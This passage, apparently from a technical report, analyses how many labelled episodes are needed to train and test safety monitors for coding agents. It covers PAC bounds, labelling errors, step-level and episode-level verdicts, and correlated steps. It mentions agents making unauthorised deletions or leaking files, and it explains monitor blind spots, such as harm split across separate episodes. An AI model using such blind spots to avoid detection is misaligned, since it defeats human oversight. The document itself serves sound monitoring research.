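L(ĥ) ≤ L* + C · [ √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ],

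where C is a constant. At L* = 0 the square root vanishes and the realizable rate remains. When L* is well above zero and n is large, the square root dominates and gives the agnostic rate. The two terms are equal when L* = (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.10 for 1,000 episodes in the running example.

Lower bounds of this shape go back to a 1996 book by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. For a long time nobody knew whether any training method could match them at every L*. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every proper learner, including one that picks the monitor with the fewest training errors, the first term is larger by a factor of √(ln(1/L*)) on some distribution. Their theorem applies when L* lies between c · d ln(n/d)/n and 1/c, for an unspecified constant c. If L* = 0.02 is within that range, the factor is about 2, so a proper learner would need nearly four times as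 many examples where the first term dominates.

The proof uses a class in which every monitor flags exactly d of about d/L* kinds of episode, even though all of them are safe. An improper learner can flag none of them, but a proper learner must wrongly flag d kinds, so it has to find out which are the least common.

Hanneke and colleagues also gave the first method that provably beats plain error minimisation here. It searches for two nearly optimal monitors that disagree on many episodes. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of these episodes, so a large part of their mistakes lies there, and the best achievable error on the remaining episodes is lower than L*. The method repeats the search on the remaining episodes, then trains one monitor for the episodes on which every pair agreed and another for the rest. This removes the loss in the first term but multiplies the second term by ln⁵(n/d),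 which is about 650 at n = 3,900 and d = 101.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) closed the remaining gap in August in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. They start with the problem of predicting one hidden label from n inputs and the other n − 1 labels. The known labels leave two candidate strings of n labels, which differ only in the hidden position, and a prediction rule must choose one. A complete rule chooses from every such pair among the 2^n possible strings. Each choice is a mistake if the rejected string is the true one, so every rule makes mistakes on some strings, but a good rule makes most of its mistakes on strings that no monitor in the class fits well.

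Mathiasen and colleagues prove that some rule makes at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d mistakes, over all n hidden positions, on any string that the best monitor fits with k mistakes. The coefficient of 1 on k is essential, because an earlier rule's coefficient of 15 would have allowed an error of 15 times L*. To turn the rule into a monitor, they average its predictions from successively longer portions of the data, then use a further block of labelled episodes to choose the score above which the monitor flags an episode. The method does not require L* or δ as inputs, and the resulting monitor is generally improper. The constant C in their theorem is 7 × 10⁸.

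A monitor that names the type of violation has more than two possible outputs. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) establishes the optimal rate for this case, which uses two different measures of capacity in place of d.

### The running example in numbers

For d = 101 and δ = 0.05, d + ln(1/δ) is 104. Setting every constant to one gives a rough idea of scale:

| Assumption | Examples needed for ε = 0.05 | Excess error with 1,000 examples |
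|---|---|---|
| Some linear monitor is perfect (L* = 0) | 2,100 | 0.10 |
| The best linear monitor errs on 2% (L* = 0.02) | 3,900 | 0.15 |
| Nothing known about L* | 41,600 | 0.32 |

By this estimate, the developer's 1,000 episodes are too few for any of the three rows, while 50,000 independent examples would be enough for all of them. The value of step labels therefore depends heavily on how many independent examples the 50,000 dependent steps are equivalent to.

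No theorem supports setting the constants to one, and the proven figures are much larger. Høgsgaard's formula gives 45,700 examples for a linear monitor that makes no errors on its training data. Another published formula, (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)), gives 68,000. It appears in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which is about certifying that a control system stays within a set of safe states.

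For the agnostic case, Sutherland's lecture notes give the sufficient number

n ≥ (8/ε²) · max{ln(2/δ), 4d ln(32d/ε²)},

which is 18.2 million here. Much of that comes from simplification. The formula is a convenient solution of an inequality that already holds at about 920,000 examples, so tidier algebra alone multiplied the requirement by 20.

| Guarantee | Examples needed for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
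| Realizable, Høgsgaard's formula | 45,700 |
| Realizable, formula used by Wu and colleagues | 68,000 |
| Realizable, vote of three (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy) | 21 billion |
| Agnostic, Sutherland's formula | 18.2 million |
| L* = 0.02, Mathiasen and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The methods with the best rates have by far the weakest numerical guarantees. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem has a constant of 10⁷, which makes its guarantee weaker than the classical bound until n/d exceeds roughly 2 to the power of 5 million. The constant is this large because the proof uses loose estimates at each step, so it doesn't imply that a vote of three monitors would perform badly. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy wanted to establish how the error depends on d, δ and n, and any constant is enough for that.

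Lower bounds need the same caution. Kontorovich and Pinelis found a calculation error in a textbook's lower bound for agnostic learning. The proof supports a minimum number of examples only 1/4,096 as large as the textbook claimed.

Bounds for one particular training method can be much tighter. Wu and colleagues also use a theorem about convex optimisation, which applies to finding the best solution that satisfies n randomly drawn constraints. With confidence 1 − δ, the solution violates a new constraint with probability at most (2/n)(v + ln(1/δ)), where v is the number of variables. A support vector machine solves a problem of this kind, in which each labelled episode is a constraint requiring the boundary to keep that episode on the correct side by some margin. For the linear monitor, v is 102, counting one variable for the quantity to be minimised, which gives a requirement of 4,200 episodes,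 only twice the rough figure. The bound holds only if a linear rule can separate the safe episodes from the unsafe ones in any training set.

General bounds are therefore more useful for estimating how the number of episodes scales than for setting a budget. They indicate that doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of episodes needed, halving the tolerated excess error multiplies it by between two and four depending on L*, and higher confidence requires few extra episodes. A developer can better judge a particular monitor by testing it on labelled episodes held back from training. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the finished monitor with N = 1, whatever its VC dimension. With 600 independent test episodes, the true error is less than 5 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence.

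### Consistent labels that no monitor can match

L* can be above zero even when every label is correct and the same episode would always get the same label, because the class of rules can be too simple to fit the labels. For example, whether deleting a machine is safe may depend on what the user authorised, and a linear rule on 100 features may be unable to express that.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such labels require fewer examples to learn from than noisy ones. The answer depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its monitors disagree. If K is finite, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With d and δ fixed, it also grows as K^(1/3), compared with K in earlier work.

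The saving comes from memorisation. Without label noise, the learner can memorise the correct label of each input it sees, so uncertainty remains only about inputs missing from the training set.

This doesn't help the developer in the running example. If the features can take any real values, two different linear rules usually disagree on infinitely many inputs, so K is infinite. For every such class, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as ln(1/δ)/ε². For some classes of each dimension d, it must grow at least as fast as d/ε². Memorisation also requires inputs that recur, and two runs of a coding agent are rarely identical. The result is compatible with the bound of Mathiasen and colleagues, which covers every distribution with a given L*, whether the errors come from noisy labels or from a class that is too simple.

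### Random labelling errors

Suppose a labeller gives the wrong verdict with probability η, independently of the episode and of the other labels. A monitor with true error e then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The error rate measured against the noisy labels rises with the true error rate e as long as η is below one half, so the most accurate monitor also agrees most often with those labels. More data therefore still leads to the right monitor, but more slowly, for two reasons. A perfect monitor appears to err at a rate of η, so L* = η. Differences between monitors are also multiplied by 1 − 2η, so with η = 10% a true gap of 5 percentage points looks like a gap of 4.

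The general bound, again with C = 1, gives the middle column of this table for a true error of 5%. The bound assumes that some linear monitor could classify every episode correctly.

| Share of labels flipped at random | General bound with L* = η | Allowing for independent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2% | 4,100 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 11,100 | 3,300 |
| 20% | 29,600 | 5,800 |

The middle column is too pessimistic for this kind of noise, because its figures must hold for every distribution with the same L*. A perfect monitor and one whose true error is ε disagree on a share ε of episodes. Only those episodes help training tell the two apart, since a wrong label on any other episode counts as a mistake for both. Over n examples, the monitors' mistake counts differ by (1 − 2η)εn on average, with a standard deviation of about √(εn). The average difference is much larger than the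 standard deviation once n is well above 1/((1 − 2η)²ε). The right-hand column therefore divides the realizable figure by (1 − 2η)².

The same reasoning applies if the error rate varies between episodes but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half, an assumption known as Massart noise. Labellers probably make more mistakes on borderline episodes. If they are close to guessing on many of these, the saving disappears and the general bound is safer to use.

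Noisy labels also distort test results. If 10% of the test labels are flipped, a perfect monitor has a measured error rate of about 10%, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it needs more training.

### Systematic labelling errors

A labeller may instead make the same mistake every time. For example, a language model labelling the training episodes might mark an agent's unauthorised deletion as safe whenever the agent later acknowledges it, as the agent in the virtual-machine episode did. If the features record both the deletion and the acknowledgement, a linear monitor can reproduce this mistake exactly. L* measured against the labels may then be zero, and training may converge at the fast realizable rate to a monitor that marks any acknowledged deletion as safe.

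More episodes don't correct labelling errors. If the labels are wrong on a share b of episodes, and the monitor's output differs from the labels on a share e, its true error lies between b − e and b + e. Extra data can push e towards zero, but the true error then approaches b. If b is 3%, a developer cannot reach a true error of 1% by collecting more episodes from the same labeller.

The damage can exceed b when the wrong labels hide what distinguishes one monitor from another. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) constructs a case in which an adversary who may corrupt a share η of the labels makes every example look safe. Any learner that must choose its monitor from the class, even at random, then has a worst-case expected error of at least 2η(1 − η), even with unlimited examples. For η = 3%, that is 5.8%. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an error of only 3%, but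 it would catch no unsafe behaviour.

Testing on held-out episodes doesn't expose a systematic labelling error if the same person labelled the training and test episodes, because the monitor and the test labels share the mistake. Two annotators who follow the same mistaken rule also agree with each other, so the kappa of 0.82 that Felicia and colleagues measured is evidence against a large amount of random error but not against a shared systematic one.

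Detecting the problem requires verdicts from a more trustworthy source, such as a reviewer who checks what the user authorised. If the reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen episodes and confirms every label, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the labels are wrong. The calculation is the same as for a single fixed monitor.

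## From step verdicts to an episode verdict

The bounds so far are for independent examples with one verdict each. But a monitor that watches a coding agent as it works gives a verdict after every step, and the developer flags the whole episode if any of those verdicts is "unsafe". To judge step t, the monitor reads the user's task and all the steps up to t, which form a prefix of the episode. An episode of 50 steps has 50 prefixes, and each contains all the shorter ones. The linear monitor in the running example works this way if its 100 features summarise the prefix.

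### Step error and episode error

If the monitor gives a wrong verdict on one step in a thousand, between 0.1% and 5% of 50-step episodes will contain at least one mistake, depending on how the mistakes are distributed. The monitor makes 0.05 mistakes per episode on average, so the share is highest, at 5%, when no episode contains more than one. It is lowest, at 0.1%, when the monitor gets every step wrong in one episode out of a thousand and makes no other mistakes. If mistakes are independent across steps, the share is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%.

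A single false alarm is enough to flag a safe episode, so the risk of a wrong verdict grows with the number of steps. Anthropic's judge blocked 0.4% of benign tool calls. At that rate, with independent errors, it would block at least one call in 18% of safe episodes with 50 calls. A monitor catches an unsafe episode if it flags any one of the unsafe actions. If its misses were independent, a monitor that misses 17% of unsafe actions would miss only 3% of episodes with two such actions, but the misses probably aren't independent. In the virtual-machine episode, for example, a monitor that accepted the agent's choice of machines would probably miss both the killing of processes and the removal of folders.

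This relation between the two errors limits what step labels can achieve. A developer who knows only the step error needs it to be 0.1% to guarantee an episode error of 5% over 50 steps. In the realizable case, with all constants set to one, that takes 104/0.001 = 104,000 independent steps. Even if all 50 steps of an episode were independent, collecting that many would take 2,080 episodes, the same as the rough figure for a monitor that gives one verdict per episode. The fiftyfold gain in examples would only offset the fiftyfold stricter accuracy requirement. In the agnostic case, where the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε², bounding episode error through step error would take 50 times as many episodes as judging the episode directly.

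Labelling errors accumulate in the same way. If a labeller has an independent 1% chance of mislabelling each step, 39% of safe 50-step episodes will contain at least one wrong label.

### One episode as one example

Treating each episode as a single example avoids the question of how its steps depend on each other. Suppose the developer fixes a monitor before seeing the data and draws m training episodes independently from one distribution. Whether the monitor errs on an episode depends only on that episode, so its errors on different episodes are independent, and each has the same probability, the monitor's episode error. If the episode error is above ε, the monitor gets all m episodes right with probability below (1 − ε)^m. The steps within an episode can affect the episode error, but this bound holds however those steps depend on each other.

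The earlier calculation for a single fixed monitor therefore applies with episodes in place of examples, so 59 episodes without a monitor error are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the earlier bound for a finite class containing a perfect monitor also applies to episodes. For 20 prompts, the bound is again 120 episodes, whether each has 5 steps or 500. Length still matters indirectly, because it is harder to find a prompt that judges every step of a 500-step episode correctly.

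### How the requirement grows with episode length

Balcan and colleagues study reasoning traces, such as mathematical proofs and puzzle solutions, in which a language model writes one step after another and a verifier checks each step given the previous ones. Their argument also applies to agents because it uses only three facts: an example is a sequence, the verifier gives a verdict on each prefix, and a faulty sequence has a first faulty step. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) make the link to agents in a later paper, *Verify to Amplify*, where they give "Is this action safe given the current plan?" as one question a verifier might answer.

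In their basic setting, the label on each training episode gives the position of the first unsafe step or indicates that there is none. A monitor is correct on an episode if it passes every prefix before that position and flags the prefix that ends there. Its later verdicts don't count. This is stricter than requiring the right episode verdict, because a monitor that flags a harmless step before the first unsafe one is wrong even though its verdict on the episode is right.

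For a class with infinitely many monitors, the proof counts patterns of mistakes:

- Each monitor gets each of the m training episodes right or wrong, which gives a pattern of m outcomes.
- Two monitors with different patterns must disagree on at least one prefix.
- The m episodes contain at most mT prefixes, so there are at most Γ(mT) patterns, where Γ is the growth function of the class.
- By Sauer's lemma, Γ(mT) is at most (emT/d)^d.

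The class can produce every pattern of mistakes on m episodes only if 2^m ≤ (emT/d)^d. The left side doubles with each additional episode, and the right side grows with the episode length T only as T^d, so the capacity, which is the largest possible m, is of order d log T for long episodes. Balcan and colleagues state in their theorem that if some monitor in the class is perfect, (d log T + log(1/δ))/ε episodes are enough, up to a constant factor.

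They train by choosing any monitor that makes no mistakes on the training episodes. The standard bound for that method has an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which the theorem leaves out. Applying the earlier majority vote of three monitors at each step should remove this factor by the same argument.

Solving 2^m = (emT/d)^d numerically gives m ≈ 10.5d at T = 50 and m ≈ 14.2d at T = 500. The values in the last column of the table come from substituting the larger growth function into the classical realizable bound, which has explicit constants.

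| Steps per episode | Capacity | Capacity for d = 101 | Episodes needed for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 101 | 45,700 |
| 50 | at most 10.5d | 1,058 | 71,100 |
| 500 | at most 14.2d | 1,438 | 85,600 |

Lengthening episodes from 50 steps to 500 raises the requirement by only a fifth. Even going from 1 step to 50 raises it by less than the capacity column suggests, because the classical bound already contains a logarithm of the number of episodes, and ln T is added to that logarithm. The optimal bound for single verdicts has no such logarithm, so replacing its d with 1,058 raises the rough figure tenfold, from 2,100 episodes to 21,200. The capacities are also upper limits. At T = 1, the same equation gives about 3d, although the true capacity is d.

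In an appendix to the same paper, Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect monitor. The training labels may now be any sequence of verdicts, and they compare the learner with the monitor that disagrees with those labels on the fewest episodes, again counting only steps up to the first "unsafe" label. For finite classes, they prove that the earlier agnostic bound holds, up to a constant, with episodes as the examples. For classes of VC dimension d, they state, without a full proof, a requirement of order (d log T)/ε², ignoring further logarithms, and remark that the usual proof adapts easily. In the running example, with a capacity of 1,058 and constants of one, this comes to about 424,000 episodes.

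The agnostic case is also more likely to apply to long episodes. Even if the best linear monitor errs on only 0.1% of steps, its error per episode, L*, may be as high as 5%.

### Learning from episode verdicts alone

Most public benchmarks provide one verdict per episode, and the theory of learning from such labels is called multiple-instance learning. The learner receives bags of instances and one label per bag, which is positive if at least one instance is positive. Here, each episode is a bag and its prefixes are the instances. Thomas Dietterich and colleagues introduced the problem in 1997 for drug design, where a molecule can take several shapes and binds to its target if at least one of them fits, but an experiment shows only whether the molecule binds.

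Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, assume that bags (here, episodes) are independent but allow any dependence between the instances (here, prefixes) within a bag. This is essential because the prefixes of an episode overlap almost completely. They show that monitors that give an episode different verdicts must disagree on at least one of its prefixes, which leads to the same equation as before. The capacity of the class of episode verdicts is therefore at most 10.5d for episodes with 50 prefixes. Their published formula, max{16, 2d log₂(2er)} for episodes with up to r prefixes, is a simplified solution of that equation and gives 16.2d. The result holds for any fixed rule that turns step verdicts into an episode verdict, such as flagging an episode only after two unsafe steps.

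Sabato and Tishby also prove that the logarithm is necessary for some classes. A simple example has three episodes of eight steps each and eight monitors, numbered 0 to 7. Monitor k can flag only step k + 1, and the three binary digits of k determine in which episodes it does so. Monitor 5, which is 101 in binary, flags step 6 in the first and third episodes. Together the eight monitors produce all eight labellings of the three episodes. Yet they shatter no pair of steps, because no monitor flags steps at two different positions, and two steps at the same position receive at most two of the four possible labellings. A class of dimension 1 on steps thus has dimension at least 3 on episodes. Combining d copies of this construction gives a class of dimension at most d whose episode verdicts have dimension at least d⌊log₂ r⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

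Linear rules behave similarly to that artificial class. Sabato and Tishby place the steps of several episodes around a circle, ordered so that every subset of the episodes appears somewhere as a run of neighbouring points. A straight line can cut off any such run, so it can flag exactly the episodes in that subset. With 50 steps per episode, a line in the plane can shatter six episodes this way, but at most three single steps. For n features and r steps per episode, the construction gives a capacity of at least ⌊n/3⌋⌊log₂ 2r⌋. The capacity in the running example is therefore between 198 and 1,058, compared with 101 for a linear monitor that reads each episode as one set of features.

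A monitor can learn to give correct episode verdicts without learning which steps are unsafe. Sabato and Tishby give the extreme case, in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, so all the labels are positive and no amount of data distinguishes the two types of instance. Similarly, suppose every unsafe agent episode in the data contains both a search for passwords and an upload to an outside server, and no safe episode contains either. A monitor that flags only the search and one that flags only the upload would both fit the labels and score perfectly on similar episodes. In use, the monitor that flags the search would stop the agent before it had the passwords, while the other would act only at the upload.

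### Finding the monitor by computer

These bounds count episodes and ignore the computing time needed to find a good monitor, which can be prohibitive. For example, some monitors flag a step when each feature lies within its own range, so the flagged region is a box. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 result by Auer and colleagues that no algorithm can learn from bag labels and return such a box in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of features unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe is false.

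Other classes are easier. Sabato and Tishby describe an algorithm that takes any efficient method for learning from single steps that tolerates errors among the "unsafe" labels, and turns it into an efficient method for learning from episode verdicts. The algorithm labels every step with its episode's verdict. These labels are all correct in safe episodes, but many are wrong in unsafe ones, so for episodes of r steps each "unsafe" label gets only 1/r of the weight. The algorithm trains a step monitor on these labels and keeps it if it does better than flagging everything. It then uses a technique called boosting, which repeats the process with more weight on the episodes that earlier monitors got wrong and combines all the monitors into one.

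With 5,000 episodes of 50 steps, the guarantee for this method requires about 2.7 million rounds of training. The number of episodes its error bound requires also grows roughly as r² instead of log r. Sabato and Tishby's example of a suitable step learner handles smoothed linear rules, not the sharp threshold in the running example. So a developer may have enough information in the episode verdicts to identify a good monitor, but no practical method that is guaranteed to find it.

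### What each kind of label adds

According to recent results about models that generate text, knowing the position of the first unsafe step can remove the dependence on T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers generators that produce T binary outputs one by one, each determined by the input and the earlier outputs. If the training data include all the intermediate outputs, and some generator in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with T, though the bound contains a constant that depends on the class. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) reports that Li has since proved an optimal bound, which for binary outputs is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

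A monitor can be rewritten as a generator of this kind, although neither paper is about monitors. The input is the finished episode. Output t is "unsafe" if an earlier output was "unsafe" or if the monitor flags the first t steps. The last output is the episode verdict, and the position of the first "unsafe" output determines all T outputs. An earlier "unsafe" output has the same effect for every monitor, so the rewriting leaves the VC dimension at d.

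Some classes of generators are much harder to learn when only the final output is labelled. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs classes whose capacity grows as T times d, because each output changes the next input. The capacity of monitors grows only with the logarithm of T, because a verdict on one step doesn't change later steps in a recorded episode.

The table below shows the comparison for the running example, assuming that some linear monitor is perfect. The middle column gives the largest number of yes-or-no answers that one label can be worth.

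| Kind of label | Information per episode | Capacity that determines the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for the episode | 1 bit | Between 198 and 1,058 |
| Position of the first unsafe step | 5.7 bits | 101 |
| A verdict on every step | 50 bits | 101 |

In this worst-case analysis, marking the first unsafe step reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of between 2 and 10, and labelling later steps doesn't reduce it further. Recording the first unsafe step probably takes little extra effort, since a labeller who judges an episode unsafe has usually found a step that made it so. Labels on later steps may still help in practice by giving the monitor more examples of unsafe behaviour.

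*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a large model to supply both step labels and whole-solution labels for training smaller models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Each trained model then had to pick the best of 500 solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data tested, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The comparison holds the number of solutions fixed, so it doesn't show how best to spend a fixed labelling budget.

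### Outcome and step supervision in reinforcement learning

A theoretical argument against needing step labels comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare process supervision, which gives a reward for each step, with outcome supervision, which gives only the total for the episode. They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in episode length, and attribute any gap seen in experiments to the algorithms.

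Jia and colleagues fit a model of step rewards so that its totals match the observed totals, then use the fitted rewards in place of the missing ones. The model might overrate one step and underrate another so that the errors cancel in every total in the data, then fail when a new agent takes only one of those steps. They rule this out by assuming that the process is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. The first and second halves of an episode are then independent given the state halfway through. If the model's errors varied widely over the first half, the second half couldn't reliably cancel them, and the totals wouldn't match.

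The result rests on several assumptions:

- The outcome is the exact sum of the step rewards.
- The class of reward models contains the true one.
- The episodes are independent and come from one agent.
- The data cover the states and actions that the new agent will visit.

Coverage is the largest ratio of how often the new agent takes an action in some state to how often the old agent did. The bound grows with this single-step ratio, not with the ratio for whole episodes, which can be far larger. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 50 particular actions in a row, the ratio is 2 for each step but about 10^15 for the episode.

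Language-model agents fit these assumptions badly. An agent's next action can depend on anything in its history, so the state has to include the whole history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case coverage of steps reduces to coverage of whole episodes, which removes the main benefit. An "unsafe" verdict also isn't a sum of step labels, because it doesn't indicate how many steps were unsafe. A developer can fix this by counting only the first unsafe step, but the state must then record whether one has already occurred. The polynomial factor can also be large, since the number of episodes in the bound grows as the cube of the episode length, which is 125,000 for 50 steps.

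The conclusion also depends on working from recorded data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for some problems, an agent that learns while acting needs exponentially more experience with outcome feedback than with feedback on every step. Neither result directly measures how much data it takes to train a monitor, which classifies episodes rather than choosing actions. For a monitor used on the same agent that produced its training data, the bounds from multiple-instance learning are more relevant.

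### Harmless steps that are unsafe together

All of these bounds compare the trained monitor with the best one in its class, so they offer little if every monitor in the class is blind to some kind of unsafe behaviour. Consider again the leak in which an agent moves a confidential file to a shared workspace and later publishes a link to that workspace. Suppose three kinds of episode are equally common:

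- The agent moves the file and never publishes a link: safe.
- The agent publishes a link to a workspace with nothing confidential in it: safe.
- The agent moves the file and then publishes the link: unsafe.

A monitor that reads each step in isolation can flag the third kind of episode only by flagging the move or the link, and it then also flags one of the safe kinds. Every such monitor is wrong on at least a third of episodes, and more labelled data can't reduce this error rate. The only exception is when a step reveals its context, for example if the command that creates the link also prints the names of the files it exposes.

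A monitor that reads prefixes can get all three right with a linear rule. Let x₁ be 1 if the workspace already contains a confidential file and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the current step publishes a link and 0 otherwise. The rule x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0 flags only the link that exposes the file. The first unsafe step is still well defined, because publishing the link is unsafe given the earlier steps. The log T bound therefore applies unchanged, provided that the features describe the prefix.

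Choosing those features may be hard. A developer who doesn't know in advance which facts matter could instead give the linear monitor all 100 features of each of the last w steps. Its dimension is then 100w + 1, or 5,001 if it covers all 50 steps. A ten-step window reduces the dimension to 1,001, but the monitor then misses the leak if the agent publishes the link 30 steps after moving the file.

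If the developer knows which summary of the earlier steps to use, taking those steps into account requires almost no extra labelled data. In one example from Balcan and colleagues' paper on learning verifiers, each step is a number, and a step is valid if the starting number minus the running total lies within an unknown interval. An agent that makes payments fits this description, because even a small payment can take the total over what the user authorised. The monitor has to learn only the two ends of the interval, so its VC dimension is at most 2, however many payments there are.

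Reading the full prefix doesn't help if the harm is spread over several episodes. When the agent moves the file in one episode and publishes the link in the next, no prefix contains both steps. The developer could join related episodes into one longer episode. Doubling T this way adds little to the bounds, but it halves the number of independent examples.

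## Correlated steps and the measurement of a monitor's error

Once training has finished, the developer has one fixed monitor and wants to know how often it errs. This is easier than training, because there is no class of monitors to search and so no capacity to allow for. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error measured on n independent test episodes is within ε of the true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

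n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 test episodes. (The earlier figure of 600 guards only against an underestimate.)

This requirement would leave only 262 of the 1,000 labelled episodes in the running example for training. It is higher than a good monitor needs, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error rate near 50%, where random variation is greatest. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small test sets, because in its simulations both contained the true value about as often as they should, while the usual textbook interval did so too rarely. If a monitor makes five mistakes on 100 independent episodes, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. If the monitor makes no mistakes, the textbook interval has zero width, even though the true error rate may be above zero.

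A developer may also hope to get by with fewer test episodes by counting steps instead, since each episode contains 50 verdicts. How much the extra verdicts help depends on how strongly the monitor's mistakes cluster within episodes.

### The design effect

Let z equal 1 if the monitor's verdict on a step is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average of z is the step error. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the z values of two steps from the same episode. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes it equivalently as the proportion of the variance that comes from differences between groups, which here are episodes.

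The value of ρ depends on the monitor as well as on the agent. If a monitor misinterprets what the user authorised, it may misclassify a long run of steps in one episode and none in the next, which makes ρ high. On the same episodes, a monitor that misclassifies an occasional unusual command has a low ρ.

To see what ρ does to a measurement, let s² be the variance of z for a single step. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. An episode of T steps has T pairs of the latter kind, each contributing s², and T(T − 1) pairs of different steps, each contributing ρs². Dividing by T² gives the variance of the episode's average:

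(s²/T) · (1 + (T − 1)ρ).

A’Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, derives the same formula for repeated measurements on one patient. Without correlation the variance would be s²/T, so 1 + (T − 1)ρ is the factor by which correlation inflates it. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Averaging over m independent episodes divides the variance by m and leaves the factor unchanged. The effective sample size is therefore

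mT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.3 in the running example, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 50,000 steps give an estimate about as precise as 3,200 independent steps would. For a monitor with a step error of 5%, the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples) is then 0.39 percentage points. A developer who treated the steps as independent would report 0.10 percentage points.

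| Steps per episode | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,900 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 20,200 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 31,300 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit | None | 33,300 | 3,300 | 1,000 |

The table gives the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes. At ρ = 0, every step counts as a separate observation. At ρ = 1, the monitor is either right on every step of an episode or wrong on every step, so each episode counts as one observation. In between, the effective sample size cannot exceed m/ρ, however long the episodes are. At ρ = 0.3, lengthening episodes from 50 steps to 500 increases it by only 4%.

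This limit assumes that ρ stays the same as episodes get longer. If distant steps are only weakly correlated, the average correlation over all pairs of steps falls as T grows, and the limit rises at a rate that depends on the mixing time.

The effective sample size of 3,200 describes a variance, so putting it into Hoeffding's inequality gives no valid guarantee. Applying the inequality to whole episodes gives a valid one, because the episodes are independent and each episode's share of wrong verdicts lies between 0 and 1. So 738 episodes are enough to measure the step error to within 5 percentage points, however the steps depend on each other. For the episode error, 1,000 episodes give only 1,000 observations, no matter how many steps they contain.

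### How many steps to label in each episode

A developer who pays for labels can choose between more episodes and more labelled steps per episode. Suppose that producing an episode costs c_e and labelling one step costs c_s, and that the labeller judges t randomly chosen steps in each of m episodes. The total cost is m(c_e + t·c_s), and the variance of the measured step error is (s²/m)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/t). With a fixed budget, m is inversely proportional to the cost per episode, so the variance is proportional to

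(c_e + t·c_s)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/t) = c_e·ρ + c_s(1 − ρ) + t·c_s·ρ + c_e(1 − ρ)/t.

Only the last two terms depend on t. One rises with t and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

t = √( c_e(1 − ρ) / (c_s·ρ) ).

If an episode costs ten times as much as a step label and ρ = 0.3, the best t is 4.8, or about 5. In the running example, producing 1,000 episodes and labelling all 50,000 steps costs as much as 60,000 step labels. The same budget could buy any of the following:

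| Labelled steps per episode | Episodes | Labelled steps | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,454 | 5,454 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 7,700 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 8,100 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 3,200 |

Labelling five steps per episode makes the budget almost three times as effective as labelling every step. The exact number matters little, since labelling ten steps works nearly as well as labelling five.

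The cost ratio is harder to estimate than it appears from the formula. To judge step 30, a labeller has to read the 29 steps before it, and can then label those with little extra work. The cost of reading then belongs in c_e. If that raises the ratio from 10 to 100, the best t rises to 15. The formula also covers only how precisely the step error is measured. Labelling five random steps usually isn't enough to tell whether the whole episode was safe, or where the first unsafe step was.

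### Episodes that share a scenario

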